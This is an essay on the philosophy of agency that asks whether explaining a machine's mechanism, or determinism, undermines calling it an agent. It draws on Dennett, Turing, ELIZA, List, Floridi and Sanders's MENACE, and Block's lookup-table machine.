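# Whether a system whose workings are understood is still an agent, and whether determinism matters

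## The question and the ideas it depends on

An agent is, roughly, a system that pursues goals by acting on how it represents its situation. Adult humans are the standard example, and most people would add dogs and crows. There is more disagreement about machines. A common argument is that if we can explain how a machine works part by part, it is only a mechanism and was never an agent. But this argument may also imply that people are not agents. Biologists have partly explained how people work in the same way, and if the laws of nature fix in advance what a machine does, they may fix what people do too.

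Sumpy, a program from the 1990s, shows how the dispute starts. It wandered around a Unix computer's file system, compressed files, made backups, and went to sleep when the computer was busy. Separate pieces of code did these jobs, each with its own access to standard Unix commands, and they hardly communicated. Stan Franklin, who helped write Sumpy and understood how it worked, still called it an agent. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) write that when they told acquaintances they worked on agents, the acquaintances often objected that agents sounded just like computer programs. Someone who had seen Sumpy's code might have said the same of Sumpy and denied that it was an agent.

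### Known, predictable, determined

That reply could rest on any of three claims. The first is that somebody knows how Sumpy works, and the second is that somebody can predict what it will do. The third is determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later, including Sumpy's next move. People move between these claims as if they were the same, perhaps because all three are usually true of a simple machine, but in other systems one can easily be true without the others.

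A deterministic system can be unpredictable. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, remarked in 1950 that shifting a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Physicists call systems with this kind of sensitivity chaotic. Even if the laws governing the snow were deterministic, nobody would ever measure its state precisely enough to predict the avalanche.

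In a digital computer, a small error about the machine's present state does not grow in this way, but an observer may still be unable to predict what the machine will do. Turing had put a short program on the computer at Manchester which took in one sixteen-figure number and gave back another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. He knew how the program worked, and each reply followed from its instructions, but an outsider had only the replies to go on. Predictability therefore depends on how much information and time the observer has, as well as on the system.

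Understanding how a system works does not imply that it is deterministic. An engineer can build a computer that consults an electronic die and understand every component of it, but if the die is truly random, the machine's behaviour is not determined. Prediction also often requires no knowledge of the mechanism. If a friend has promised to be at a restaurant at eight, the person waiting can be confident that she will arrive at about that time without knowing anything about her neurons.

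The blunt acquaintance has to choose what disqualifies Sumpy as an agent. If it is predictability, that counts against reliable friends too. If it is determinism, reading Sumpy's code was irrelevant, because determinism, if true, applied to Sumpy before anyone read the code, and it applies to the acquaintance too. The remaining option is that being understood disqualifies Sumpy, which is odd, because whether Sumpy is an agent would then depend on what other people have found out. A better version of this objection holds that the explanation reveals something missing in Sumpy, and whether that works depends on what an agent must have.

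### What people mean by "agent"

Definitions of an agent range from requiring almost nothing to being very demanding. *Agents*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, calls anything that acts in an environment an agent, including people, dogs, the wind, gravity and a lamp. An agent with preferences is "purposive", and whoever is modelling something chooses whether to treat it as purposive. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define an agent almost as broadly, as a system that starts a change in its environment, and they accept that this definition doesn't distinguish a man from an earthquake.

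The best-known definition in computer science adds perception. In their textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They distinguish the "agent function", a table that pairs every possible history of inputs with an action, from the "agent program", which is whatever inside the machine produces those pairings. An observer could in principle fill in the table from outside by trying the inputs and recording what happens. Since the definition refers only to sensing and acting, nothing anyone finds in the program could show that a system is not an agent. Sumpy is an agent on this definition, and so is a pocket calculator, which one could view as choosing to display "4" after the keys for two plus two. Russell and Norvig use the calculator example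 themselves, and say that analyzing it this way would hardly help anyone understand it. They intend the notion of an agent as a tool for analysis, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. "Sumpy is not an agent" could then only mean that calling it one isn't useful.

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would exclude some programs, because every program qualifies under Russell and Norvig's wording if receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting. After reviewing about ten definitions then in circulation, they proposed their own, under which an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in ways that affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because it runs once and stops until someone calls it again, and the payslips it prints do not normally change what it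 reads next. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that watches the typist and corrects on the fly might pass. Sumpy qualifies, and so does a thermostat, as they admit with some embarrassment. The acquaintance who says "just a program" has made a checkable mistake, because all software agents are programs and the only question is which programs meet the conditions. Reading a program's code may help to answer that question, but the answer does not depend on whether the code is readable.

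More recent work looks harder at what is inside. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency, and they name seven capacities that such an architecture can have to a greater or lesser extent:

- representing the environment, its own state and the behaviours open to it
- having goals
- assigning expected values to those behaviours
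- selecting among them
- planning and monitoring itself
- learning from the gap between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less without outside control

A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of this. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the floor for dust has some, and on this account there is little reason to deny that it is an agent in a modest sense. A speck of dust blown around the same room is not an agent, even if it traces a similar path. Engineers know how such a vacuum cleaner works, and on this account their knowledge is the evidence for calling it an agent, because it shows that the vacuum cleaner really has a map and a goal.

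Philosophers of action have mostly required more of an agent. In a common formulation, an agent acts on beliefs and desires; for example, she goes to the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some in it. The philosopher Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, starts from the related idea that some things must be "up to" an agent. She objects to Floridi and Sanders that once earthquakes count as agents, the word "agent" adds nothing to "cause" or "force". She tests her own view on the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system forms hypotheses, then designs experiments and runs them on a robotic platform. The system looks autonomous compared with a machine that only carries out the experiments, but compared with a human scientist it follows a largely pre-set routine within the limits of a robot arm, and could equally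 be called highly automated. Van Lier leaves open which description is right. Her example shows how the acquaintance's complaint might have some substance, though the worry would then be that the routine leaves nothing for the machine to decide, which is much more specific than the worry that somebody understands it.

In the most demanding sense of the word, an agent is a being that can be morally responsible, one that it can be fair to praise or blame. A toddler reaching for a biscuit acts on a belief and a desire but is not yet an agent in this sense. Sumpy surely isn't one either, but we can tell that without reading its code, and we understand the toddler's inner workings about as poorly as anyone's. Determinism also looks most threatening to agency in this sense. Philosophers are divided between compatibilists, who think free will is possible even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists,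 who think determinism would rule it out.

### Three stances toward a thermostat

The definition in terms of beliefs and desires is hard to apply because we can't find a belief by opening a system and looking inside. In his paper *Intentional Systems* (1971), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what sort of system we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He distinguished three stances, or strategies, that a person can take toward the same object. The usual example is a thermostat.

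Taking the physical stance means predicting the thermostat's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. A strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other. Once it bends far enough, the strip touches a contact, current flows and the boiler lights. This method works in principle for anything physical, but the work soon becomes unmanageable. *The Intentional Stance*, a set of teaching notes from Lancaster University, gives the example of a computer running a chess program. Working out its next move from the physical state of its circuits would be possible in principle, but would take an enormous amount of work.

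Predicting what a system will do takes less work from the design stance than from the physics, because one simply assumes that the parts do what they were built to do. A thermostat is built to turn the heating on when the temperature drops below the setting, so one can predict that it will without knowing whether it contains a metal strip or a microchip. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, recalls Dennett's example of a traveller in a motel who sets the bedside alarm clock and relies on it without thinking about how it keeps time. The prediction fails when the device is broken, and then someone has to go back to the physics.

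Taking the intentional stance toward a system means ascribing beliefs and goals to it and assuming that it acts sensibly on them. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, applies this stance to the thermostat. At noon it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch was the way to get there. Most readers find this faintly silly, and Bennett's remarks about animals suggest why. An animal may look for food in many different ways, set off by many different sensory inputs. Saying that it is looking for food identifies what these episodes have in common, which a physiologist's account of each one would not. The thermostat has one input and one response, and the workings of its metal strip already explain everything it does.

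All three descriptions can be true of the thermostat at noon. They differ in how much detail about the system they include and how much work they save. It is a separate question whether the last one reports a fact about the system or is merely convenient. Stephen Stich's essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that, for Dennett at first, an object counted as an intentional system as long as treating it as rational was a useful way to predict it. One can settle that without deciding whether the object really has beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett sets out two opposed views of belief itself. On one, having a belief is like being infected with a virus, an internal matter of fact about which outsiders make educated guesses. On the other, it is like having style or talent, and nothing further inside could overrule a well-informed judgement. If the first view is right, someone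 could open up a machine and find that it never had beliefs, whereas on the second, opening it up is the wrong way to look for them.

### How people noticed the habit

People tend to stop applying words like "intelligent" to a machine once its workings are familiar, a tendency known as the "AI effect". In 2004 Pamela McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence, described it as a paradox of the field that when researchers solve a problem, people stop regarding the solution as a sign of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had complained in 2002 that once people understand a system, they call it "just computation". The usual example is chess, which many people had taken as a mark of intelligence when played well. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics replied that the machine had relied on brute force. The pattern is real, but it concerns only when people apply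 a word, and leaves open whether they were wrong to take the word back or wrong to have applied it in the first place.

In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed and never finished, Ada Lovelace warned that people tend first to overrate a remarkable new thing and then, in reaction, to undervalue it. A few lines later she made her famous objection that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Her objection is about where the machine's results come from, but it is easily read as a claim that the machine can never surprise the person who instructs it. Turing answered that reading in 1950. He said that machines surprised him all the time, because a person can know the instructions without having worked out all their consequences. He also noticed, as he had in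 a 1948 remark about intelligence and the observer's state of mind, that when people are told how a machine might do something admirable, they find the method "really rather base".

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the classic statement in *ELIZA* (1966), which opens with the saying that to explain is to explain away. He applies the saying to programs that dazzle even experienced observers. Once someone explains such a program plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away; it stands revealed as a mere collection of procedures". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted readers to do this to his own program, and said that few programs had ever needed it more. People often misread the passage as a protest against the habit.

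ELIZA held typed conversations, most famously in the manner of a psychotherapist. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research on human-machine conversation and never set out to invent the chatbot. The program scans a sentence for keywords, which may be ranked, and keeps the highest-ranking one. It then tries the patterns attached to that keyword until one fits. Given "It seems that you hate me", a pattern built around "you" and "me" splits the sentence into four parts. A corresponding rule discards the first part, keeps "hate", and produces "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat any other word in the place of "hate" the same way, whatever it meant. If the program finds no keyword, it prints a stock remark such as "Please go on", or occasionally brings back something it stored earlier.

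Weizenbaum reports that some people who used ELIZA were very hard to convince that they were not talking to a human being, and he attributed this to assumptions they supplied themselves. A therapist who hears about a boat ride and says "Tell me about boats" presumably has a reason, so users assumed that the program had one. Knowing that ELIZA was a program did not always stop people from treating it like a person. The Open University retells Weizenbaum's story of the secretary who had watched him work on the program for months, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. However, knowing that something is a program is much less than knowing the procedures it follows.

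Weizenbaum seems right that ELIZA did not understand what it was told. He wrote that the mark of understanding is the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one is told, and that this requires a program to at least keep selected parts of its input. ELIZA discarded nearly all of its input. It had no model of the user and could not have noticed if someone who said he was unmarried later mentioned his wife. Weizenbaum hoped that a successor would build such a model, and nothing in his paper implies that the successor would stop counting as understanding once he had explained it too. The explanation of ELIZA counted against it because of what it revealed about the program. An equally complete explanation of another program might reveal a memory, a model of its surroundings and a goal that governs what it does next.

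## Whether explaining the parts removes the agent

Some people hold a stronger view, that any complete explanation of ELIZA, whatever it revealed, would have counted against the program. They think we see a system as intelligent, or as an agent, partly because we can't see how it works.

### Turing on the observer's state of mind

Alan Turing came close to this view in the last section of a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that how intelligent we consider something's behavior depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". One person might therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, did not.

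This is hard to dispute as psychology, but it doesn't tell us which of the two men is right. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing was making a claim about the concept of intelligence, and took people's responses to be part of what intelligence is. Some philosophers similarly hold that a ripe tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight in normal light. To apply this to intelligence, one has to say who the normal observer is and what the normal conditions are. Proudfoot finds both in the imitation game, Turing's test in which an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden human and tries to tell which is which. Her version of his criterion is that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game with no restriction on topics. Passing is enough for intelligence but not necessary, since Turing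 accepted that an intelligent machine might fail.

Her reading has some support in the 1948 report, which goes straight from the remark about our state of mind to "a little experiment". A judge plays chess against a person and against a "paper machine", meaning someone who follows written rules as a computer would. Turing said the judge might find it quite hard to tell the two opponents apart. He said he had tried something like this himself, and that playing against a paper machine gave him a definite feeling of pitting his wits against something alive. He presumably knew he was playing against a set of rules, so for him the explanation had not removed the impression.

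Several scholars reject Proudfoot's reading. Peter Millican reads "emotional" as a warning to guard against prejudice in our judgements of intelligence. Bernardo Gonçalves objects that a concept resting on subjective reactions would be mathematically empty and would have led Turing to build a machine that deceives people instead of one that learns. Shlomo Danziger thinks Turing's concern was whether society would come to see machines as intelligent. Proudfoot replies that Turing used "emotional" in several senses, only one of which referred to irrational objections, and that he designed the game to keep bias out, for example by hiding the machine. Against Danziger, she points out that Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll, and that he expected people to belittle a machine's methods, as he said in the BBC radio discussion *Can automatic calculating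 machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952).

Even if Proudfoot is right about Turing, it doesn't follow that explaining a machine makes it less intelligent. The interrogator whose response counts is not an expert on machines and can't see inside this one. An engineer who has read the program is in the wrong conditions for judging, like someone looking at the tomato through green sunglasses. If the engineer stops being impressed, the machine is still as intelligent as it was before. This is odd, because we would normally expect the engineer to be the better judge. The criterion is also somewhat unstable. If everyone learned a good deal about machines, the average interrogator would be harder to impress, and Proudfoot would have to say whether the average interrogator of 1950 or of today should decide.

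Proudfoot finds the same pattern in Turing's remarks on whether a machine can originate anything, a question closer to agency. Turing compared a machine that learns from examples to a schoolchild. A teacher is pleased when a pupil does something interesting that nobody explicitly taught, and if a machine did the same, Turing was inclined to say that it had originated something. He expected the machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. But schoolteachers are also ignorant of what goes on inside their pupils' brains, and few people would say that a child's ideas would stop being her own if her teacher learned how her brain worked.

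### A forum's argument about bugs

*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the stronger view to agency. The poster takes agency to be the capacity to act and make choices, and guesses that it is often a manifestation of the observer's inability to explain and predict. When a program misbehaves, its users may feel that a hostile intelligence is opposing them, and some swear at it, while the programmer who wrote it mostly sees a bug. Video game characters seem less like agents as a player learns to predict them. A nurse told the poster that nurses learn to treat difficult patients similarly, as algorithms that need debugging. The poster thinks a being that could predict us perfectly would see us as automatons.

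The poster thinks something gives the impression of agency when we have no useful prediction of what it will do, as when a tornado keeps turning up wherever someone tries to escape to. The poster doesn't mean randomness, since someone who knows that a coin is fair can predict quite a lot about a long run of tosses.

A reply from a commenter who played the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Brawl* gives the idea some support. The commenter became so much better than a group of friends that beating them felt like playing against the computer. When a friend shielded, the commenter only had to get behind them, wait for the inevitable roll, and punish it. Then the best player in the state, whom the commenter still couldn't reliably beat, reviewed a replay, pointed out the commenter's own habits, and said "you play like a robot, in a bad way."

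But the friends were still choosing when to roll. They chose badly and in the same way every time, so they no longer seemed like serious opponents. Another commenter makes the same objection more generally, complaining that the post shifts between the capacity to act, intelligence and personhood. A predictable player may look stupid but still has the capacity to act. The same commenter suggests that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, seems intelligent even to its programmers when they play against it, because they know how it works but can't predict its next move. The commenter is also glad that a thing's moral status doesn't depend on "an attribution that I can only make in ignorance".

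A different commenter recalls being delighted when the text editor Emacs, told to replace "blue" with "red", also changed "Blue" to "Red" and "BLUE" to "RED". It gave the same feeling of agency that a bug can give, although nothing had gone wrong. This commenter thinks that evolution has made us too quick to see agency, since it is safer to suspect a storm of having intentions than to overlook a real enemy, and that we can learn from these mistakes only about a fault in how we detect agency, not about agency itself. The poster rejects the word "mistakes", arguing that agency is relative to the observer, so there is no true agency against which to judge apparent agency. The poster adds that a superintelligence would see us as mere processors.

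A commenter who had written a simulation of a robot offers a counterexample. In its hunting mode, the robot predictably finds and eats virtual particles of food. The commenter knows exactly how it works and is still "quite willing to say it has agency", more limited than people's but the same sort of thing. The commenter also gives a better explanation of the *Brawl* story, which is that the friends seemed mechanical because they were predictably wrong. If the expert had been able to predict them because they kept finding the right move, nobody would have compared them to robots. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List uses himself as an example of someone whose choices are predictable. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant because they know he prefers one, and the choice is still his.

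The robot's programmer understands it completely and still sees it as an agent, which disproves the claim that nobody can do both. But the poster could reply that the programmer just finds the word "agent" convenient, so the case doesn't settle whether the robot is one. Showing that it is would require a reason to think that a description in terms of agency can remain true after someone has explained all the parts.

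### The argument from levels

List offers such a reason. His paper is about free will, which he thinks requires a system to be an intentional agent (one that acts on beliefs and desires), to have alternatives to choose from, and to control what it does. A critic might agree that it is useful to talk as if some AI systems were agents but insist that they are really just mechanisms. List's answer is roughly as follows.

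1. One can describe the same system at several levels. A computer is a physical object with electricity flowing through its microchips. It is also carrying out a huge number of binary logical operations, and it may be running a program that plans routes.
2. A true description at a low level does not make a higher one false. The computer really is planning a route, even though everything it does involves electricity in microchips, and no software engineer could manage with the electrical description alone.
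3. Human beings have a low-level description too, in terms of neurons and electrochemical signals, which is the right one for some medical purposes. To explain why people vote as they do or turn up for work, we have to describe them as agents.
4. A true mechanical account therefore can't by itself rule out that a system is an agent. If it could, it would rule out people.
5. For a machine, as for a person, one should ask whether describing it as an agent explains its behaviour well.

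Under the parity argument in steps 3 and 4, anything that supposedly disqualifies a machine from agency must also count against humans. List quotes Dennett's description of a person as an assembly of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, with no extra ingredient. Anyone who thinks mindless parts can't make up an agent has to explain how they do so in humans.

An opponent can accept the conclusion for people as well and say that nobody is an agent. That is consistent, but it gives up the contrast between people and machines that the objection to machines relied on. A more promising reply is that people and machines contain different kinds of mechanism and only one kind is enough for agency. List's argument doesn't exclude this, but the opponent would then have to identify a difference between the two kinds other than that we understand one of them.

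A low-level account sometimes shows that a higher-level description is false. In the eighteenth century Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited the Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Someone who examined all its contents would have found gears, levers and a human chess player, and would have learned that the machine was not playing chess. Step 2 is therefore right only if it means that a mechanical account does not necessarily make a description in terms of agency false.

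List also points out that people often ask for an explanation of an AI system because the low-level account doesn't help them. If a self-driving car fails to stop at a junction, they can't learn why from a printout of its calculations. A useful answer might be that the car misread the sign. That answer mentions what the car represented, so in this case explaining the machine means describing it more like an agent. List thinks this gives engineers a reason to build systems with stable states that work like beliefs and goals. The explanation also has to be true, since a car could give a plausible account of misreading a sign that had nothing to do with why it didn't stop.

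### Rainbows, gnomes and Martians

John Keats complained in his poem *Lamia* that cold philosophy, roughly what we call science, would empty the haunted air and the gnomed mine and unweave the rainbow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, replied in a 2008 post. *Seq Rerun Explaining vs. Explaining Away*, a page that reopened discussion of the post, summarizes his reply: the air has lost its haunts and the mine its gnomes, "but the rainbow is still there". Science explained the rainbow but explained the gnomes away. Yudkowsky also points out that the full explanation of my belief that I am wearing socks includes the socks, while the full explanation of why I see a lake in a desert mirage does not include a lake.

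We can check whether explaining an agent has removed it by looking at whether the explanation still contains what we thought was there. Users of ELIZA supposed that the program had some reason for asking about boats, but the full explanation contains only a keyword and a rule. When a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the room avoids a table leg, the full explanation does contain the map.

In Yudkowsky's terms, whether agency is explained, like the rainbow, or explained away, like the gnomes, depends on what people mean by calling something an agent. If they mean that it contains something beyond its parts, a complete account of the parts would explain the agent away, in people as much as in vacuum cleaners. But a complete account could show that they are right if they mean that it acts on a representation of its surroundings to achieve a goal.

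Some philosophers would still say that the agent is dispensable once the physics is complete. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagined Martians with enough computing power to predict everything we do from physics alone, without thinking of us as having beliefs or desires. One of them watches a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. The Martian can predict every movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But many other movements and words would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In Dennett's view, if the Martian doesn't see this, it has missed a real pattern in the world.

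He then imagined a prediction contest between the Martian and a human observer. A woman answers the telephone, and the human hears her say that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating the motions of an immense number of particles. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian. The Martian's method is more general and, as far as it goes, never wrong. Its physics accounts for every event, but the Martian misses a truth about which differences between events would have mattered.

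List gives a more exact account of this, using the idea of a difference-making cause. Suppose a committee member raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. His intention is the difference-making cause only if he would not have raised his arm without it, and would have raised it with the same intention in other similar circumstances. The precise state of his neurons at that moment probably fails the first condition, because if a few neurons had fired slightly differently, he would likely still have intended to vote yes and raised his arm. This doesn't conflict with physics, since the intention consists in some state of his brain and body, but the exact state is too specific to be what his vote depended on.

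Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every element, whether or not anyone has found that description. He used the Game of Life as an example, a grid of cells that John Conway invented. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One group of five live cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. Someone who knows this can predict that an undisturbed glider will be 100 squares away along the diagonal after 400 steps, without working out what any cell does in between. The glider is still a real pattern by Dennett's definition, even though the rule for every cell is fully known.

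Showing that a system has a real pattern is only part of showing that it is an agent. Gliders and pendulums have short descriptions too, and neither is an agent. The pattern would also have to be one that we can't state without mentioning something like goals and representations. Researchers have tried to formalize comparisons of this kind, as a later section describes. A pattern of Dennett's sort doesn't depend on what anybody knows, so if agency is such a pattern, the LessWrong poster was wrong to make it relative to the observer, although observers may well differ in whether they need to notice it.

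### The chess computer

List's treatment of a simple case raises a problem for his own position. A chess computer considers the legal moves and picks the one that scores best on an objective function, a formula that puts a number on how good an outcome is. That sounds like an agent choosing among options to reach a goal, but List says we could equally well describe the computer without mentioning choice. Its states are the possible positions on the board, and a fixed rule takes each position to exactly one next position. Because this explanation is feasible, and by some standards simpler, he thinks treating the computer as a choice-making agent would be an over-interpretation. He says the same of the thermostat. But he thinks we could ascribe choice-making agency to an AI system, as we do to people, if it were so complex that explanations without agency were "practically infeasible".

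But whether an explanation is feasible depends on who is doing the explaining. Engineers might build a machine so complicated that they can explain it only as an agent, then ten years later have the tools to explain it circuit by circuit. If agency requires that other explanations be infeasible, the machine was an agent for ten years and then stopped being one, although nothing inside it changed. The same problem arises with Turing's two men, who judge the same machine differently because one of them has found out its rules. Dennett's Martians pose a harder problem, because they can feasibly explain human beings without mentioning agency.

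List's reply depends on a disagreement with Dennett. In at least some of his writings, Dennett holds that to be an agent is to be usefully predictable from the intentional stance. List treats this predictability only as evidence of agency. He compares it to his driving licence, which indicates that he can drive but isn't what his ability to drive consists in. Similarly, the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity is real. On this realist view, the engineers' machine didn't change after ten years, and people don't change when a Martian looks at them. At most, some observers have lost one reason to believe they are looking at an agent.

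If the need to explain something as an agent is only an indicator of agency, then agency doesn't come and go with our knowledge. But not needing to explain something that way is then weak evidence that it isn't an agent, just as not having a licence is weak evidence that someone can't drive. This weakens what List can say about the chess computer. List's refusal to ascribe choice to it seems to follow a cautious rule that we shouldn't credit a system with more than we need to explain it. The rule seems sensible, but following it doesn't show whether the computer makes choices.

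One could test whether the chess computer is an agent by looking directly for the capacities that agency requires, using List's own definitions. On his account, a belief represents how things are, while a desire represents a state to bring about or ranks several such states. The computer stores the position on the board and ranks the positions that it might reach. It also seems to do fairly well on his test for difference-making causes. Changing the objective function so that the computer tries to lose its queen would change its moves, but running the same program on a different make of chip would not, at least if it searches to the same depth. So a critic could use List's tests to argue that a chess computer has a very narrow kind of agency. List does allow that agency can be narrow or rich, and that judgements about free will may come in degrees.

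The explanation that is supposed to replace the agent also relies, in practice, on the agent's objective function. There are more than 10<sup>40</sup> legal chess positions, so nobody could list the next position for each one. The practical way to state the rule is that the computer moves to whichever position its search scores highest, which refers to the objective function again. List concedes in a footnote that one might argue this way. An ordinary thermostat's whole rule can be stated in a line or two about the temperature and the switch, without mentioning an objective.

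List can escape the difficulty only if an explanation in terms of agency is better because it captures something that the others leave out. If it is better merely because the others are too much work for us, his critics are right that agency has become a measure of our ignorance. His account of difference-making causes suggests that he could accept this condition, though he would probably have to be a little more willing to count chess computers as agents.

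### The matchboxes

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders start from a very broad definition of an agent, which includes earthquakes, and add three conditions. An agent must be interactive, meaning it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, meaning it can also change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes. They accept that whether a system meets these conditions, and so counts as an agent, depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider.

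They illustrate this with MENACE, a machine for learning noughts and crosses that the British computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it might have to move, treating rotations and reflections of the board as the same. Each box contains coloured beads, with one colour for each legal move. On MENACE's turn, an operator finds the box for the current position, picks a bead at random and makes the matching move. If MENACE loses the game, the operator removes a bead of the colour picked from each box used. After a draw, the operator adds one bead of that colour to each of those boxes, and after a win, three. Moves that lead to defeat become rarer, and after enough games MENACE no longer loses.

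Suppose the box for the empty board starts with two beads for each of the three possible openings: a corner, an edge and the centre. The chance of opening in a corner is then 2 in 6. If MENACE opens in a corner and wins, the box gains three corner beads, and the chance rises to 5 in 9. If it is beaten instead, the box loses one corner bead, and the chance falls to 1 in 5.

Someone who watches a single game sees MENACE respond to its opponent and make moves that the board doesn't determine, but can't see it learn. At this level it is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable, so it isn't an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament without looking into the boxes sees its rule for choosing moves change, because it now opens in a corner more often than before. At this level MENACE meets all three conditions. Someone who can see the beads and has read the instructions finds that the rule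 never changed. MENACE always draws at random from whatever is in the box, and only the contents change. At this level it isn't adaptable, and Floridi and Sanders conclude that it isn't an agent.

Floridi and Sanders apply the same reasoning to software. If users can read a program's code, they can see that it is just following rules. If the seller hides the code, the appropriate level for users is one that leaves the code out, and at that level a program that learns may well be an agent. This suggests that a company could stop its product from being an agent by publishing the source code. Floridi and Sanders deny that the choice of level is arbitrary, because people can judge which level better suits a given purpose. But this only tells us which description to use, and the person who says "it's just matchboxes" wanted to know whether they had discovered something about MENACE.

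Someone who can see MENACE's beads can still see that it opens in a corner more often after winning that way, and the beads explain why. A person watching only the tournament describes how likely each move is given the board, which changes from game to game. The person with access to the boxes describes how likely each move is given both the board and the beads, which stays the same. Both descriptions are right, so the fixed rule doesn't prove that the learning was an illusion.

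The parity argument applies here too. A child who learns to play noughts and crosses also changes her style of play, and an observer who could see every connection in her brain might treat those connections as part of her present state. If fixed laws govern how the connections change, the observer could say that her rule never changed and only her brain's state did. The same description applies to anything that learns by physical means. By Floridi and Sanders's standard, the child would not be an agent at that level either, which is a good reason not to let the most detailed level settle whether something is an agent.

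There are better reasons to doubt that MENACE is an agent, if an agent is something that pursues goals in light of how it represents its situation. Each box stands for a position, which is a sort of representation, but nothing in the boxes represents winning. The instruction to reward wins is in the manual, and a person has to read it, find the box and move the beads. Counting the person and the manual as parts of the machine would strengthen the case for agency, but then someone who is already an agent would be doing much of the work. This objection draws on what we learn by looking inside the machine, but it would apply even if nobody had looked.

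Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use Floridi and Sanders's method to argue against them. To assess moral agency, they compare the user's view of an artificial agent with the designer's. They suppose that a table controls the agent's behaviour and ask whether the agent can modify that table. If it can't, they argue, the designer can see a difference between the agent and a human being that the user can't. On their account, such a system is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They think the designer would retain strong moral responsibility even if the system could modify the whole table and had counterparts of learning and intention that met Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

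MENACE falls between their two cases, because its beads change but the procedure for changing them is fixed. Their argument is persuasive about designers. What people know, or could easily find out, affects what we can fairly blame them for, and someone who can read the table is much better placed to foresee harm than someone who has only used the product. Looking at the mechanism may seem to remove the agent partly because it draws attention to a person who is a better candidate for blame. But a designer's responsibility doesn't settle whether the machine is an agent in the more modest sense. Someone who trains a dog to attack strangers is responsible when it bites one, but the dog still saw the stranger and went after him.

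## Thought experiments about what might be found inside a capable system

Some discoveries about what is inside a machine seem to show that it isn't an agent, as with the man hidden in Kempelen's Turk. Philosophers have since imagined machines with stranger contents, and cognitive scientists have long told a similar story about an insect. In each case, we can ask what the system lacked and whether it already lacked it before anyone looked inside.

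### A machine that looks everything up

The American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), asks readers to imagine all the conversations that two people could type in an hour. A large team records on tape only those in which one speaker always says something sensible. To decide what counts as sensible, the team might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, a very simple machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. When the interrogator replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences and types its fourth line. It continues this way for the hour.

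If the team has done its work well, the machine has a sensible answer to anything. Block nevertheless says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the only intelligence it shows is its programmers'. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. The machine only converses, but Block thinks the same method would work for action. If a creature's eyes sent its brain pictures made of a fixed number of black and white dots, it could receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time. A team could in principle list every sequence with suitable movements, and a robot following the list would behave as sensibly as a person in any situation.

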